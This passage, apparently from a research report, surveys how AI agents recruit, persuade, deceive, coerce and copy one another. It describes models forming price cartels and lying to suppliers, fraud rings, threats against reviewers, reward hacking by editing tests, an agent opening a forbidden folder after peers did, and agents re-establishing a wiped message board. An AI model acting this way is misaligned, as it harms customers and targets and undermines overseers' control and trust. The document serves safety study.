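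New recruits can also be competitors. Suppose three people know about a balloon, someone in the group is certain to find it, and two of the three each have one friend they could tell. If neither tells, all three expect $667. If only one tells, that person expects $750 and the other expects $500. If both tell, each expects $600. Each does better by telling, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither told. A group can therefore keep growing even when growth leaves its members worse off.

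The MIT team paid only for balloons that were found, so inventing a recruit earned nothing by itself. A finder could still cheat by signing up twice, with the second identity listed as a recruit of the first, and reporting the balloon under the second name. This would earn $3,000 instead of $2,000. With enough extra identities, the finder could collect nearly all of the $4,000. The team found no successful case of this in its data, possibly because the contest ended before anyone thought of it.

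Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues (2011), in *On Bitcoin and Red Balloons*, looked for a payment rule that would encourage recruiting without encouraging false identities. Their main example is Bitcoin, where computers compete to process transactions for a fee. The operator of a computer that receives a transaction has a reason not to pass it on, since every other computer that receives it becomes a rival for the fee. The proposed rule caps the length of a chain, pays each member who passed the transaction on the same small amount, and gives the one who processes it a bonus for the unused places. A false identity takes up a place that real recruits could have filled. If every participant has five contacts, one false identity shrinks the group below its creator to about a fifth of its size.

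Babaioff and colleagues combined two versions of this rule into one that gets participants to pass on the news without inventing identities, provided that at least 14 computers receive it first. The expected total payment is no more than three times the basic fee. The guarantee depends on participants expecting one another to avoid plainly bad choices. They also proved that once chains reach three levels, no rule can make honest recruiting the best choice regardless of what everyone else does. Later theory, such as *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks* (2023), also addresses participants who cheat together.

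False identities are even easier for AI agents to create, as the July message board showed. A sponsor that paid agents by the number of recruits they reported would probably get many names but much less help, so it would have to pay for results, as the MIT team did.

### Profits and rankings

An agent doesn't need a sponsor to recruit others if it profits from what the recruit does. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. The game follows a standard economic model, Bertrand competition, in which customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers keep undercutting one another until almost no profit remains.

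When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Suppose four sellers each pay 10 per unit for a product and compete for 100 customers, who each buy one unit from the cheapest seller. A price war would leave the sellers with almost no profit. If all four agree to charge 15, each sells 25 units and earns 125. If only two agree and the others charge 11, the two earn nothing, so recruiting one rival has no value until the rest join as well. Once all four have agreed, a seller that cuts its price to 14.90 takes every customer and earns 490, so the recruiter then has a stronger reason to cheat the others than it had to recruit them.

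Agents in the game colluded even after Anthropic removed every direct channel between them. They watched a public listings board and matched one another's prices to the penny. A recruit is worth only the profit it adds beyond what the agents would have made by watching each other, so recruiting adds little where silent imitation works this well.

Vending-Bench Arena, an Andon Labs simulation in which models run rival vending machines, creates a similar incentive. The models sell at the same location, can email one another, and try to end the simulated year with as much money as possible. Futurism reports that in a run from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, then wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" A price floor needs competitors to take part, and by Claude World's account, Opus 4.6 had recruited all three of its competitors.

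An agent that cares only about finishing first gains nothing from a price floor that raises every seller's profit equally. It gets ahead only by undercutting the others once they have raised their prices. This may be why GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a floor and then broke it, although wanting more money would explain that just as well.

Models respond very differently to the same incentive. In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, while Opus 4.8 did so in 4. The company suggests Fable 5 may have colluded more because it dealt with other agents much more in general. That fits the formula, since an agent that can write to its rivals with almost no effort has little reason not to try often.

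According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding and rejected it about thirty times, and never took part. Opus 5.5's goal was still to make as much money as possible, so the incentive alone can't explain what either model did.

None of the three models in the newest games colluded. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games, with an average balance of $10,530 against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. A model can win without a cartel, at least when its rivals have none. The games don't measure what an honest model would lose by staying out of a cartel that the others had joined. Although the models didn't collude, all three lied to suppliers.

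### Tasks that need more hands

An agent can also recruit others because it lacks the time or access to finish a job alone. If the recruits share their results, the recruiter gains from their work as it would from a commission, but nobody has to pay one. For example, if a recruit's recruit finds a password and posts it on a shared board, the first recruiter can use all of it, so f is close to 1. This helps explain why an appeal for help could be so valuable to the agents in July. The benefit runs out when recruits start duplicating each other's work, because a second copy of the same password is worth nothing.

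Anthropic measured how much working as a group helps agents find security flaws in software. It gave 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and 15 open-source projects to search. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. However, about half of the group's finds were in parts of the code that the separate agents hadn't been told to search. Within the code that both searched, the two methods found a roughly similar number of flaws per token.

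That evidence suggests that adding agents widens coverage without making each one much more productive. But coverage and speed may be what a recruiter needs. Anderson points out that an attacker with many agents working in parallel can take more actions before defenders respond.

Recruiting more agents can even slow a group down when their work has to fit together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to write a computer game. As the groups grew, a smaller share of proposed changes made it into the finished code, and the drop was steep for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Groups of 80 running those models submitted 876 and 980 changes and left most of them unfinished. Newer models did better, though some did so mainly by keeping to their own files.

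Agents can commit fraud more effectively as a group. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and 10 fraudsters, all of them language models. The fraudsters could post, comment and send private messages, and they tried to persuade users to transfer money. The researchers ran the simulation with and without a private channel where the fraudsters could share information and plan. When DeepSeek-R1 played the fraudsters, they defrauded 17% of users without the channel and 41% with it. The share of private conversations that ended in fraud rose from 35% to 60%.

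Accomplices helped partly by making a scam more visible. Each new comment made a fraudulent post look recent, so the network's recommendation system showed it to more users. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,548 comments, while OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 193. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 64% of the time in private conversation, slightly more often than DeepSeek-R1, but defrauded only 17% of all users because it did less to spread its scams in public.

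The extra 24 victims amount to 2.4 for each of the ten fraudsters, which roughly indicates how much agents can gain by cooperating. But this is the benefit of a channel to an existing ring, because Ren and colleagues gave all ten fraudsters the same goal in their instructions and nobody had to recruit them. It is also unclear whether a larger ring would gain more per member. In a separate comparison using DeepSeek-V3, 10 fraudsters among 100 users eventually defrauded 18% of them, and 100 fraudsters among 1,000 users defrauded 16.5%. The users' gullibility mattered far more. When the researchers replaced the model playing the ordinary users with a stronger one, the share of users defrauded by DeepSeek-V3 fell from 11% to 1%.

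In the pricing game, the vending simulations and the fraud study, agents earned no commission for recruiting others. These studies show that agents will cooperate for profit and that cooperation can be profitable, but the effect of a commission on AI agents is still a prediction from the formula.

### Training as a source of incentive

An agent may recruit others even when it has nothing to gain, because recruiting earned it rewards during training. Developers increasingly train models to work in teams, where a lead agent divides up a job and subagents carry out the parts. A run scores well when the lead agent hands out useful work and the subagents do it. This training can therefore reinforce both asking for help and agreeing to give it, which would make agents try to recruit others more often and make each attempt more likely to succeed.

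OpenAI suspects that subagent training made its agents more likely to take orders from one another in July. The British cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way, though the company hasn't confirmed it. He would be less worried if subagent training explained most of the behaviour. The alternative is that models have learned from many kinds of tasks that gathering helpers is a good way to reach almost any goal, and a developer couldn't remove that by changing one part of the training.

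Anderson expects that rewarding each agent for its own contribution would instead encourage agents to exaggerate what they did, leave work to others, or disguise their methods so that nobody else can take the credit. Such rewards might reduce recruiting, because helpers would compete with the recruiter for credit, or they might lead a recruiter to conceal how much its helpers had done.

Competition can also reward recruiting. Anthropic attributed earlier Claude models' illegal cartels, lies and threats in the vending simulation to training in running businesses and training in resisting hostile agents. Anderson writes that the behaviours disappeared when the company left this training out of Opus 4.8. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model showed none of the deception testers had seen in earlier models, but still joined price cartels, though less often. Training evidently has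 a strong influence on collusion.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competing for approval makes a model less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both versions.

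Training made the models more persuasive but usually less truthful, even though they were instructed to stick to the facts. On social media, the trained Qwen model beat its untrained version 57.5% of the time, and the proportion of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

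Even after disinformation rose by 189%, more than 95% of the posts contained none. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.8% to as low as 5.5%, so winning an audience doesn't always require more disinformation.

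None of those models recruited anybody, but a recruiter also has to persuade a listener. If developers reward agents for being chosen, the agents may learn to make dishonest appeals along with effective ones. In the formula, dishonesty raises p for the recruiter and reduces what the target actually gets from joining.

### Do ambitious goals recruit more?

Anderson argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the individual agents that form them. His argument has three parts, which he calls formation, drift and selection.

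An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power, skills and access than it has, so it is more likely to fail alone and look for help. The July agents mostly sought one another out after getting stuck, which fits this explanation. As models improve, fewer will get stuck on modest tasks, and Anderson expects the agents that still need partners to be those with the largest aims.

Drift can occur within a group if members occasionally pick up new goals, because an agent with a more ambitious goal has more reason to spread it. Selection affects which groups survive. When developers shut groups down, deliberately or by accident, the more persistent and better hidden ones will tend to remain. Anderson infers that these groups will also be more ambitious, citing how OpenAI's agents re-established a message board after the company wiped the first.

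Anderson concedes that the July incident gives his argument mixed support. The group attacked Hugging Face, but it kept to the modest goal of passing its tests. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes another group, apparently separate, that also formed around sharing answers. Anderson adds that nobody yet knows whether ambitious goals spread more readily than modest ones after accounting for how often agents try to spread each kind.

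That allowance matters because R is the number of approaches an agent makes multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. A more ambitious agent plausibly makes more approaches, but a target may be less willing to help seize control of a network than to swap hints about a test, especially if the hints help with its own task. In the earlier example, eight approaches with a 15% chance of success gave an R of 1.2. An agent with a grander plan might make sixteen approaches with a 6% chance of success, which lowers R to 0.96.

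The July evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the groups formed when agents with ordinary goals got stuck on impossible tasks. Better models won't remove that cause, because they can't complete impossible tasks either. Groups will continue to form around modest goals if developers keep setting broken tasks.

The selection argument gives more reason to expect persistent groups than ambitious ones. A group could be very persistent while seeking only test answers, and the second board may have appeared because training had rewarded agents for using the first. Staying hidden also slows a group's spread. If a group halves its approaches from eight to four to avoid attention, R falls from 1.2 to 0.6. In the earlier example, recruiting is then no longer worthwhile unless the lower risk of getting caught makes up for the lost recruits.

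## How one agent persuades, deceives or threatens another

A recruiter's expected gain depends heavily on p, the chance that a target joins and does its part. The recruiter can raise p by changing what the target prefers, what it believes about the facts, or what it stands to lose by refusing. Smith and colleagues call these persuasion, deception and coercion, and ran the first systematic experiments on how well language models can use them on one another.

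### What each one changes

Suppose the rival chain's agent wants the bakery's agent to join the flour ring. It persuades the bakery's agent if it argues that a fixed price would make the bakery's budget easier to plan, and the bakery's agent comes to prefer joining. It deceives the bakery's agent if it falsely claims that the bakery's head office has already approved the ring. It coerces the bakery's agent if it threatens to report that agent for misconduct unless that agent joins. Coercion works only if the recruiter has some power to carry out the threat.

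The recruiter's method probably affects how the recruit behaves afterwards. A persuaded agent knows what it has joined and can repeat the argument to a third chain. A deceived agent may contribute without knowing that a scheme exists, and may stop once it learns the truth. A coerced agent has a reason to leave, or to report the recruiter, as soon as the threat weakens. Smith and colleagues didn't test these predictions, because most of their conversations ended with the target's decision.

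Recruiters can also combine methods. The recruiters in July, who applied what METR calls "significant pressure", appealed to the common good and also gave a false assurance about scores.

### How the experiments worked

Each experiment paired an influencer, which made a request, with a target that could grant it. In three of the five settings, the target was a reviewer and the correct decision was to reject the request.

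In the privacy setting, the influencer worked for a fictional consulting firm and wanted approval for a feature such as a dashboard that scored employees on their Slack activity. The firm hadn't done the risk assessment that European data protection law requires. In the code setting, the influencer submitted flawed software. One program produced login tokens that an attacker could often reproduce, and another miscalculated 25 in every 10,000 invoices by a cent. In the research-report setting, the influencer submitted a draft on impulsiveness in dogs. Its authors had left out an analysis they had promised in advance, but said they had followed their plan. The reviewer always had the relevant rules and documents.

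Six models took turns as the influencer: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. Sonnet 4.6 and two smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini and Google's Gemma 4 31B, were the targets.

In baseline runs, the influencer presented its request neutrally and accepted the reviewer's first decision. In the other runs, its prompt told it to do whatever it took to win approval and named the method to use, so the results measure its ability to use each method more than its inclination to do so. The persuasion prompt forbade invented facts, while the deception prompt allowed them. The coercion prompt told the influencer to make threats, and it had tools to carry them out, for example by filing complaints against the reviewer or a named employee.

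The three review settings and a fourth setting, in which two assistants scheduled a meeting, together produced over 52,000 usable transcripts. In the fifth setting, two AI researchers worked side by side.

### What moved the reviewers

Reviewers approved about 8% of the baseline requests. Smith and colleagues measured the increase over that rate in two ways. To measure the effect of the instruction, they compared all runs in which the influencer received the prompt, including those in which it refused to cooperate, with all baseline runs. To measure the effect of an attempt, they counted only runs in which the influencer used the method in its prompt and broke none of the other rules.

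| Increase in approvals, in percentage points | Deception | Persuasion | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All review settings, effect of an attempt | 35.5 | 17.7 | 15.0 |
| All review settings, effect of the instruction | 31.2 | 18.9 | 5.7 |
| Privacy, effect of the instruction | 36.9 | 16.2 | −0.7 |
| Code, effect of the instruction | 31.4 | 27.4 | 13.9 |
| Research report, effect of the instruction | 13.6 | 10.4 | 8.6 |

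The two estimates for coercion differ so much largely because Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95% of its runs. (It also refused to deceive in 69% and to persuade in 13%.) But the higher estimate is weaker than it looks because it rests on only a fifth of the coercion runs, all from models that were willing to threaten. With a statistical method that avoids this selection, the estimated effect of a threat was 9.5 points, and a further correction lowered it to about 6.

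Apart from technique, the influencers also had more chances to win approval. A baseline run ended at the reviewer's first decision, but a rejected influencer could continue until each side had sent four messages. Most of the effect came after the reviewer's first reply, by which point the instruction to deceive had raised approvals by only 5.0 points, the instruction to persuade by 1.5 and the instruction to coerce by 0.7.

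Some reviewers might have approved any request after seeing it three more times. In deception runs without a detected lie, reviewers approved 18 percentage points more often than in comparable baseline runs, which Smith and colleagues attribute partly to the extra turns. A baseline in which the influencer politely resubmitted the same request would have shown the effect of repetition alone. But real recruiters can also persist, so the total effects are a reasonable guide to what they could gain by doing so.

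Influencers often won approval without hiding the flaw. In about 60% of the approvals under persuasion or deception, the reviewer had reclassified a problem's severity. GPT-5.4, for instance, defended the faulty invoices by pointing out to Gemma that 99.75% of the sample was correct. The most common persuasion technique, used in 87% of persuasion runs, was an appeal to authority, such as quoting the reviewer's own rulebook to it.

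### Honest arguments and false claims

Although the persuasion prompt forbade making things up, 57% of the persuasion runs in the review settings contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of baseline runs. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.4 to 81% for Grok 4.20. Runs with a false claim produced 62% of approvals under persuasion. Smith and colleagues asked each influencer afterwards whether it had said anything it believed to be false, and only about a third of those that had made a false claim said yes. Many of the others may have made theirs by mistake.

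Honest persuasion evidently works too. Attempts still rose by an estimated 17.7 points in runs with no detected false claim, close to the 18.9 points for all persuasion runs.

In the deception runs, reviewers approved 43% of requests that came with a detected false claim and 27% of the others. The gap was widest in the privacy setting (48% versus 16%), even though the reviewers there had the true records in their context. For example, Kimi told Gemma that the firm had a procedure for people who objected to the use of their data. The records contained no such procedure, but Gemma approved the request and wrote that one "is now documented".

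In the code setting the gap almost vanished, at 48% against 44%, but falsehoods may still have worked. Smith and colleagues read 30 approvals from runs without a detected false claim. In 24 of them, the reviewer had relied at least partly on a statement about how the company ran the software, such as which internet traffic could reach it. No document covered these statements, so nothing contradicted them and the scoring model couldn't count them as false.

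The success of deception also depends on the target. In the privacy setting, instructing Gemini to deceive raised approvals by 85 points with Gemma and 83 with GPT-5.4 mini, but lowered them by 10 points with Sonnet 4.6. In one rejection, Sonnet 4.6 dismissed Gemini's claim as an "in-conversation fabrication". But in the code setting, GPT-5.4's deception raised Sonnet 4.6's approvals by more than 60 points. Perhaps Sonnet 4.6 is good at checking claims against documents but too trusting when it has no document to check.

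### Threats

Gemini, Grok and Kimi made threats in nearly every coercion run. In most runs they also used a tool that put a named person's job or reputation at greater risk. One target was an early-career researcher whose tenure depended on the report's publication. The Claude models almost never threatened anyone in the review settings.

When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and stated 77% of the time that it had no bearing on their assessment. Models that threatened more often did not win more approvals. Opus 4.6 made almost no threats and won approval in 18% of its coercion runs, the same rate as Kimi, which made threats in 98% of its own. Gemini and Grok made threats in every run and won approval in 13% and 12%.

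Reviewers still approved 943 requests after a threat. Nearly all of these approvals came either at the reviewer's first reply or after the influencer had also argued its case, and reviewers who mentioned the threat never gave it as a reason for approving. The arguments alone may have persuaded them, or, as Smith and colleagues point out, the arguments may have let reviewers give in to the threat without appearing to, as happens between people and between states.

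The reviewers' explanations can't settle this. In the code setting, the rulebook required them to disregard business pressure and organisational consequences, so a reviewer that had given in would have had to write down another reason. Influencers in the experiments also had more power over reviewers than they would at most real companies, so a threat from a real colleague would probably have less effect.

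### Bargaining and research between equals

In the scheduling setting, neither agent had authority over the other. Each agent saw only its own principal's calendar. The hour one principal wanted always clashed with one of the other's commitments, and only one slot suited both principals.

| Influencer's instructions | Won its preferred slot | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly (baseline) | 2.7% | 0% |
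| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Almost all the fair negotiations ended in a compromise. Influencers that used persuasion or coercion got their preferred slot far more often, but many of those negotiations failed because the influencer held out for that slot. The coercion figures aren't strictly comparable with the others, since a configuration mistake cut those conversations from twelve messages to eight.

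Sonnet 4.6 was again much better at resisting pressure than lies. It accepted the influencer's preferred slot in about 1% of persuasion runs and 13% of coercion runs, but in 53% of deception runs. It couldn't see the other calendar, so it couldn't check what the influencer told it.

The research setting most resembles the July message board, because the influencer could reach its target only through its posts and had no means of threatening it. Two agents looked for ways to train a strong AI model using labels from a weaker one, and shared their findings on a forum. The influencer had a hidden instruction to make the other agent abandon its line of research, but the influencer was not allowed to invent facts. An AI judge recorded a change of direction if the target had moved at least halfway towards the influencer's chosen topic.

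Persuasion raised the rate of such changes by 21.4 points on average, but models differed widely. Sonnet 4.6 raised it by 62 points when persuading a copy of itself, while GPT-5.4 mini had no clear effect on any target. Success in one setting didn't guarantee success in another. GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4 mini's approvals by about 40 points in each review setting, but raised its changes of research direction by only 13 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

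Some of the prompts in this setting suggested tactics, such as running real tests and then arguing that the target's promising result fell within the margin of error. An honest colleague might make the same argument, so the target can't detect this kind of influence by looking for false statements.

All five settings involved one influencer and one target, so they don't show what happens when several recruiters press the same agent or when a target repeats the argument to others. Developers have since released stronger models, which may be better at both exerting influence and resisting it.

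### Building on what a target already believes

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* compares two ways a recruiter can appeal to a target agent: strengthening a belief the target already considers important, which the paper calls resonance, and promoting a belief the target considers unimportant.

Both agents in each conversation ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The target played one of 3,309 human characters, each based on an individual respondent to an American social survey. The influencer first drew out a belief that mattered to the character, for example that retirement improves people's lives. The target also picked an unimportant belief from a list, for example that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. The influencer then tried over a 30-turn conversation to make one of the two beliefs more extreme.

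Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was and how it felt about supporters and opponents. They also asked how much money and time it would give to the cause, whether it accepted violent protest, and whether it would go to war. They kept these questions out of the conversation so that answering them wouldn't affect what followed. In matching control conversations, the agents discussed the same belief neutrally. The comparison between the two approaches is

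Δ = (R − R₀) − (P − P₀)

where R is the target's score after the influencer worked on the important belief, P is its score after the influencer worked on the unimportant one, and R₀ and P₀ are the scores from the matching controls. Subtracting the controls matters because a target will rate an important belief more highly even if nobody tries to influence it.

Both approaches made the targets more extreme on all six measures, though support for violent protest rose only slightly when the influencer promoted an unimportant belief. This effect grew during the conversation. Strengthening one belief also strengthened related ones. For example, a target that came to care more about time outdoors might also care more about fresh air and hard work, while its view of mountains and beaches barely changed. None of the seven specific tactics tested, which included flattery, emotional support and unverified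 claims, worked best on every measure.

Because the targets were playing people, their answers show how the model predicts such a person would respond after the conversation. No target spent money or joined a protest. Some broke character and said they were neutral AIs with no feelings or time to give, although removing those answers didn't change the overall result. The comparison is also uneven because the unimportant beliefs were trivial, and almost anyone would find it harder to fight a war over mountains and beaches than over something that matters in their life.

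The main result also held in two other open models. It suggests that a recruiter could sensibly appeal to the goals already in an agent's instructions. The rival chain's agent, for example, would probably do better to present the flour ring as a way to meet the bakery's savings target than to argue for a new goal. The July agents didn't need a new goal either, since the attack seemed to serve the one they already had.

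### Learning whom to believe

A target could protect itself from a liar by noticing which sources turn out to be wrong. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world. One of them lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable. Because the reports overlapped, a false one would eventually contradict an honest one.

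Anthropic compared the agents with two simple rules: believe every report, or ignore the lying scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. Newer models generally came closer to the second rule. Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy in the route task even when the scout lied often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four shared favoured the wrong option, but individual members also held private facts that should have settled the choice in favour of the right one. The group could choose correctly only if those members recognised that their information was decisive and the others gave it enough weight to abandon the apparent consensus.

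When Anthropic gave a single agent all the facts, the agent chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 succeeded in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups of the other models succeeded in 17 to 36%, which is worse than a coin toss. The success rates don't show how often the informed member kept quiet and how often the others ignored it, and those two failures would need different remedies.

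A group that has adopted a scheme may depend on one member to correct the others. If one of the July agents had learned that the scorer checked only the flag, it would have had to convince hundreds of others that their belief about the scorer was wrong. Agents can also adopt a group's behaviour without hearing any argument for it, which would make them even harder to persuade.

### Why greater suspicion is not enough

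An agent that discounts everything its peers tell it will also discount the one peer with the decisive facts. Anthropic therefore argues that a general increase in suspicion would make agents harder to deceive but more likely to dismiss information they need. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a study of agents with hidden identities and conflicting incentives in a simulated New York, also reports a tension between completing a task and resisting adversarial steering.

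Suppose a code reviewer hears 100 arguments that a flaw is too minor to hold up a release, and 80 of them are right. A trusting reviewer accepts 72 of the right arguments and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, while a more suspicious reviewer accepts 40 and 5. The suspicious reviewer stops seven more bad releases but delays 32 more good ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad release does more than about four and a half times as much harm as a needless delay. A reviewer that could tell good arguments from bad might accept 72 and 5, stopping the same seven bad releases without the 32 extra delays.

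Mythos 5 did well on both of Anthropic's tests, so vigilance and openness can improve together. Anthropic found that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus can be wrong. However, the models did not habitually act on this without a reminder.

General wariness would also help most against threats, which targets already tend to dismiss. It would help less against a calm statement about a calendar or server that the target can't inspect, the kind of statement that deceived even Sonnet 4.6. The target needs a way to verify such a claim, or a record of how often the speaker has been right. That record is useful only if the target knows who is speaking. Anthropic's listeners could learn to ignore the lying scout because its identity never changed, but on the July board an agent with a bad reputation could post under another name.

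## How agents follow what other agents are doing

An agent can join a scheme by copying other agents, even if none of them argued for it. For example, a bakery's agent might see four rivals bidding 40 cents on the mills' portal and bid 40 cents too. Because it is responding only to their bids, it has no argument to rebut or false claim to check.

That bid could have three causes. The agent may treat its rivals' conduct as evidence that a bid of 40 is allowed, or that the mills will accept it. It may have learned to go along with its peers, whatever their conduct shows. Or the bids on the portal may have had no effect, because all five buyers run on the same model and each would have bid 40 on its own. Only the first two causes count as conformity, which means that an agent adopts a behaviour because other agents show it, but the record of bids would look the same in all three cases.

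### An experiment to separate the causes

An experimenter can separate the causes by changing what an agent sees of its peers while keeping its task and instructions the same.

| What the experimenter compares | If conduct serves as evidence | If agents go along with peers | If identical models choose alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers' conduct visible or hidden | More join when it is visible | More join when it is visible | No difference |
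| The same conduct, approved or punished | More join when it is approved | Little difference | No difference |
| The same information from a peer or from the agent's own notes | Little difference | More join when it comes from a peer | No difference |

The experimenter also has to assign the peers at random. This avoids the problem in the July incident, where the agents on the board had largely chosen to be there.

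### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic once started 30 agents running the same model on the same programming project at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to build something impressive, over half chose a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

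If each copy has a 60% chance of choosing the branch name by itself, we should expect 18 out of 30 to choose it without any influence, though someone reading the project's log might conclude that the name had caught on. Such coincidences can do damage. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a system with limited capacity all came up with the tactic of requesting jobs many times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different contexts and often different developers.

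Harmful conduct can create the same illusion. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents into 420 teams of three and added a fourth, scripted agent to each team. The three unscripted agents in a team ran the same model. Each agent had its own coding task with five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions. For example, a test might require the program to treat 1900 as a leap year. An agent could pass all five tests only by cheating, either by editing the tests or by writing the expected wrong answer into its program.

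The scripted teammate said it had cheated, said it had left the test failing and reported it, or stayed silent. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in every run under all three conditions, and none of them opened the teammate's message. In 86% of cases, the agent's code already passed the bad test before the teammate posted anything. When the teammate said it had cheated, the team's log contains that message followed by three more cheats, but the message did not influence them.

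### Conduct as evidence

Other models respond strongly to what their teammates do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with similar impossible tasks, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record that showed their teammates' code and marked it as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

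An accepted cheat shows other agents both that cheating is tolerated and how to do it. Vaid's other experiments partly separate these two kinds of evidence.

Permission increases cheating even when agents have no example to copy. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated. Withdrawing permission reduced copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

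Seeing how a teammate cheated can lead an agent to cheat even without a sign that cheating is allowed. When the record showed a teammate's cheat with no mark or sentence about whether it was accepted, 54 of 84 agents still cheated. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Even without an example of cheating, 14% of agents cheated after seeing honest code from six teammates fail, compared with none of those with an empty record. The agents probably took the failures as evidence that honest work wouldn't pass.

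Vaid also showed some agents the same accepted cheat, presented as their own earlier attempt. Of these 84 agents, 72 cheated, compared with 84 of 84 when it was presented as a teammate's work. In this comparison, a wish to go along with a peer explains at most the difference of 14 percentage points. It may explain less, since an agent could reasonably regard a colleague's accepted work as better evidence than its own.

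A message from the cheater recommending the method did not increase cheating: 53 of 84 agents cheated when they saw it, and 54 of 84 when they didn't. The code had already given them what they needed to cheat, so a scheme can spread by example, without a recruiter.

Within a single conversation, the influence also lasted after the example was gone. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the new one, compared with 32% of the rest. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if it had not.

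Models differed greatly in how they responded to an accepted cheat. Seeing one raised GPT-4.1's rate of cheating by 77 percentage points, to 86%, but GPT-5.6 Terra's by only 41 points, to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, neither Opus 5.5 nor Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated, though more than 90% of the agents running these models read their teammate's message.

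### A teammate's change of mind

Some agents are persuaded more by what a teammate does than by its arguments. *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (Laurmaa, 2026) describes an experiment at the security company Check Point. An agent on a finance team had to write a report using a file in a folder that its instructions told it not to open. The correct response was to say that it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a board with updates from ten scripted teammates.

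The agent opened the folder in 33% of runs when nobody pressed it to do so. The rate fell to 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction had been lifted, to 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the cost, and to 17% when one asked the agent to return a favour. In one reply, the agent called the rule "categorical".

The teammates then stopped arguing. They first agreed with the rule and promised to follow it, but later reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do the same. In an early version, one such reversal raised violations from 33% to 48%. In the main experiment, violations rose from 44% with no reversals to 98% with eight.

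An agent may treat a reversal as evidence that the rule can be broken, because a colleague who knew the rule and took it seriously eventually decided it could be. But eight reversals also mean that eight of ten teammates have opened the folder, so an agent that follows the majority would behave the same way. Laurmaa had also adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule about half the time, so the 98% applies to an agent that was undecided to begin with. All the runs used one model.

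The drop after direct arguments seems to contradict Smith and colleagues, whose influencers raised approvals by arguing. Smith's influencers could respond to objections, while Laurmaa's teammates followed a script. The finance agent also faced an explicit prohibition. A code reviewer has more room to be persuaded because it has to judge how serious a flaw is.

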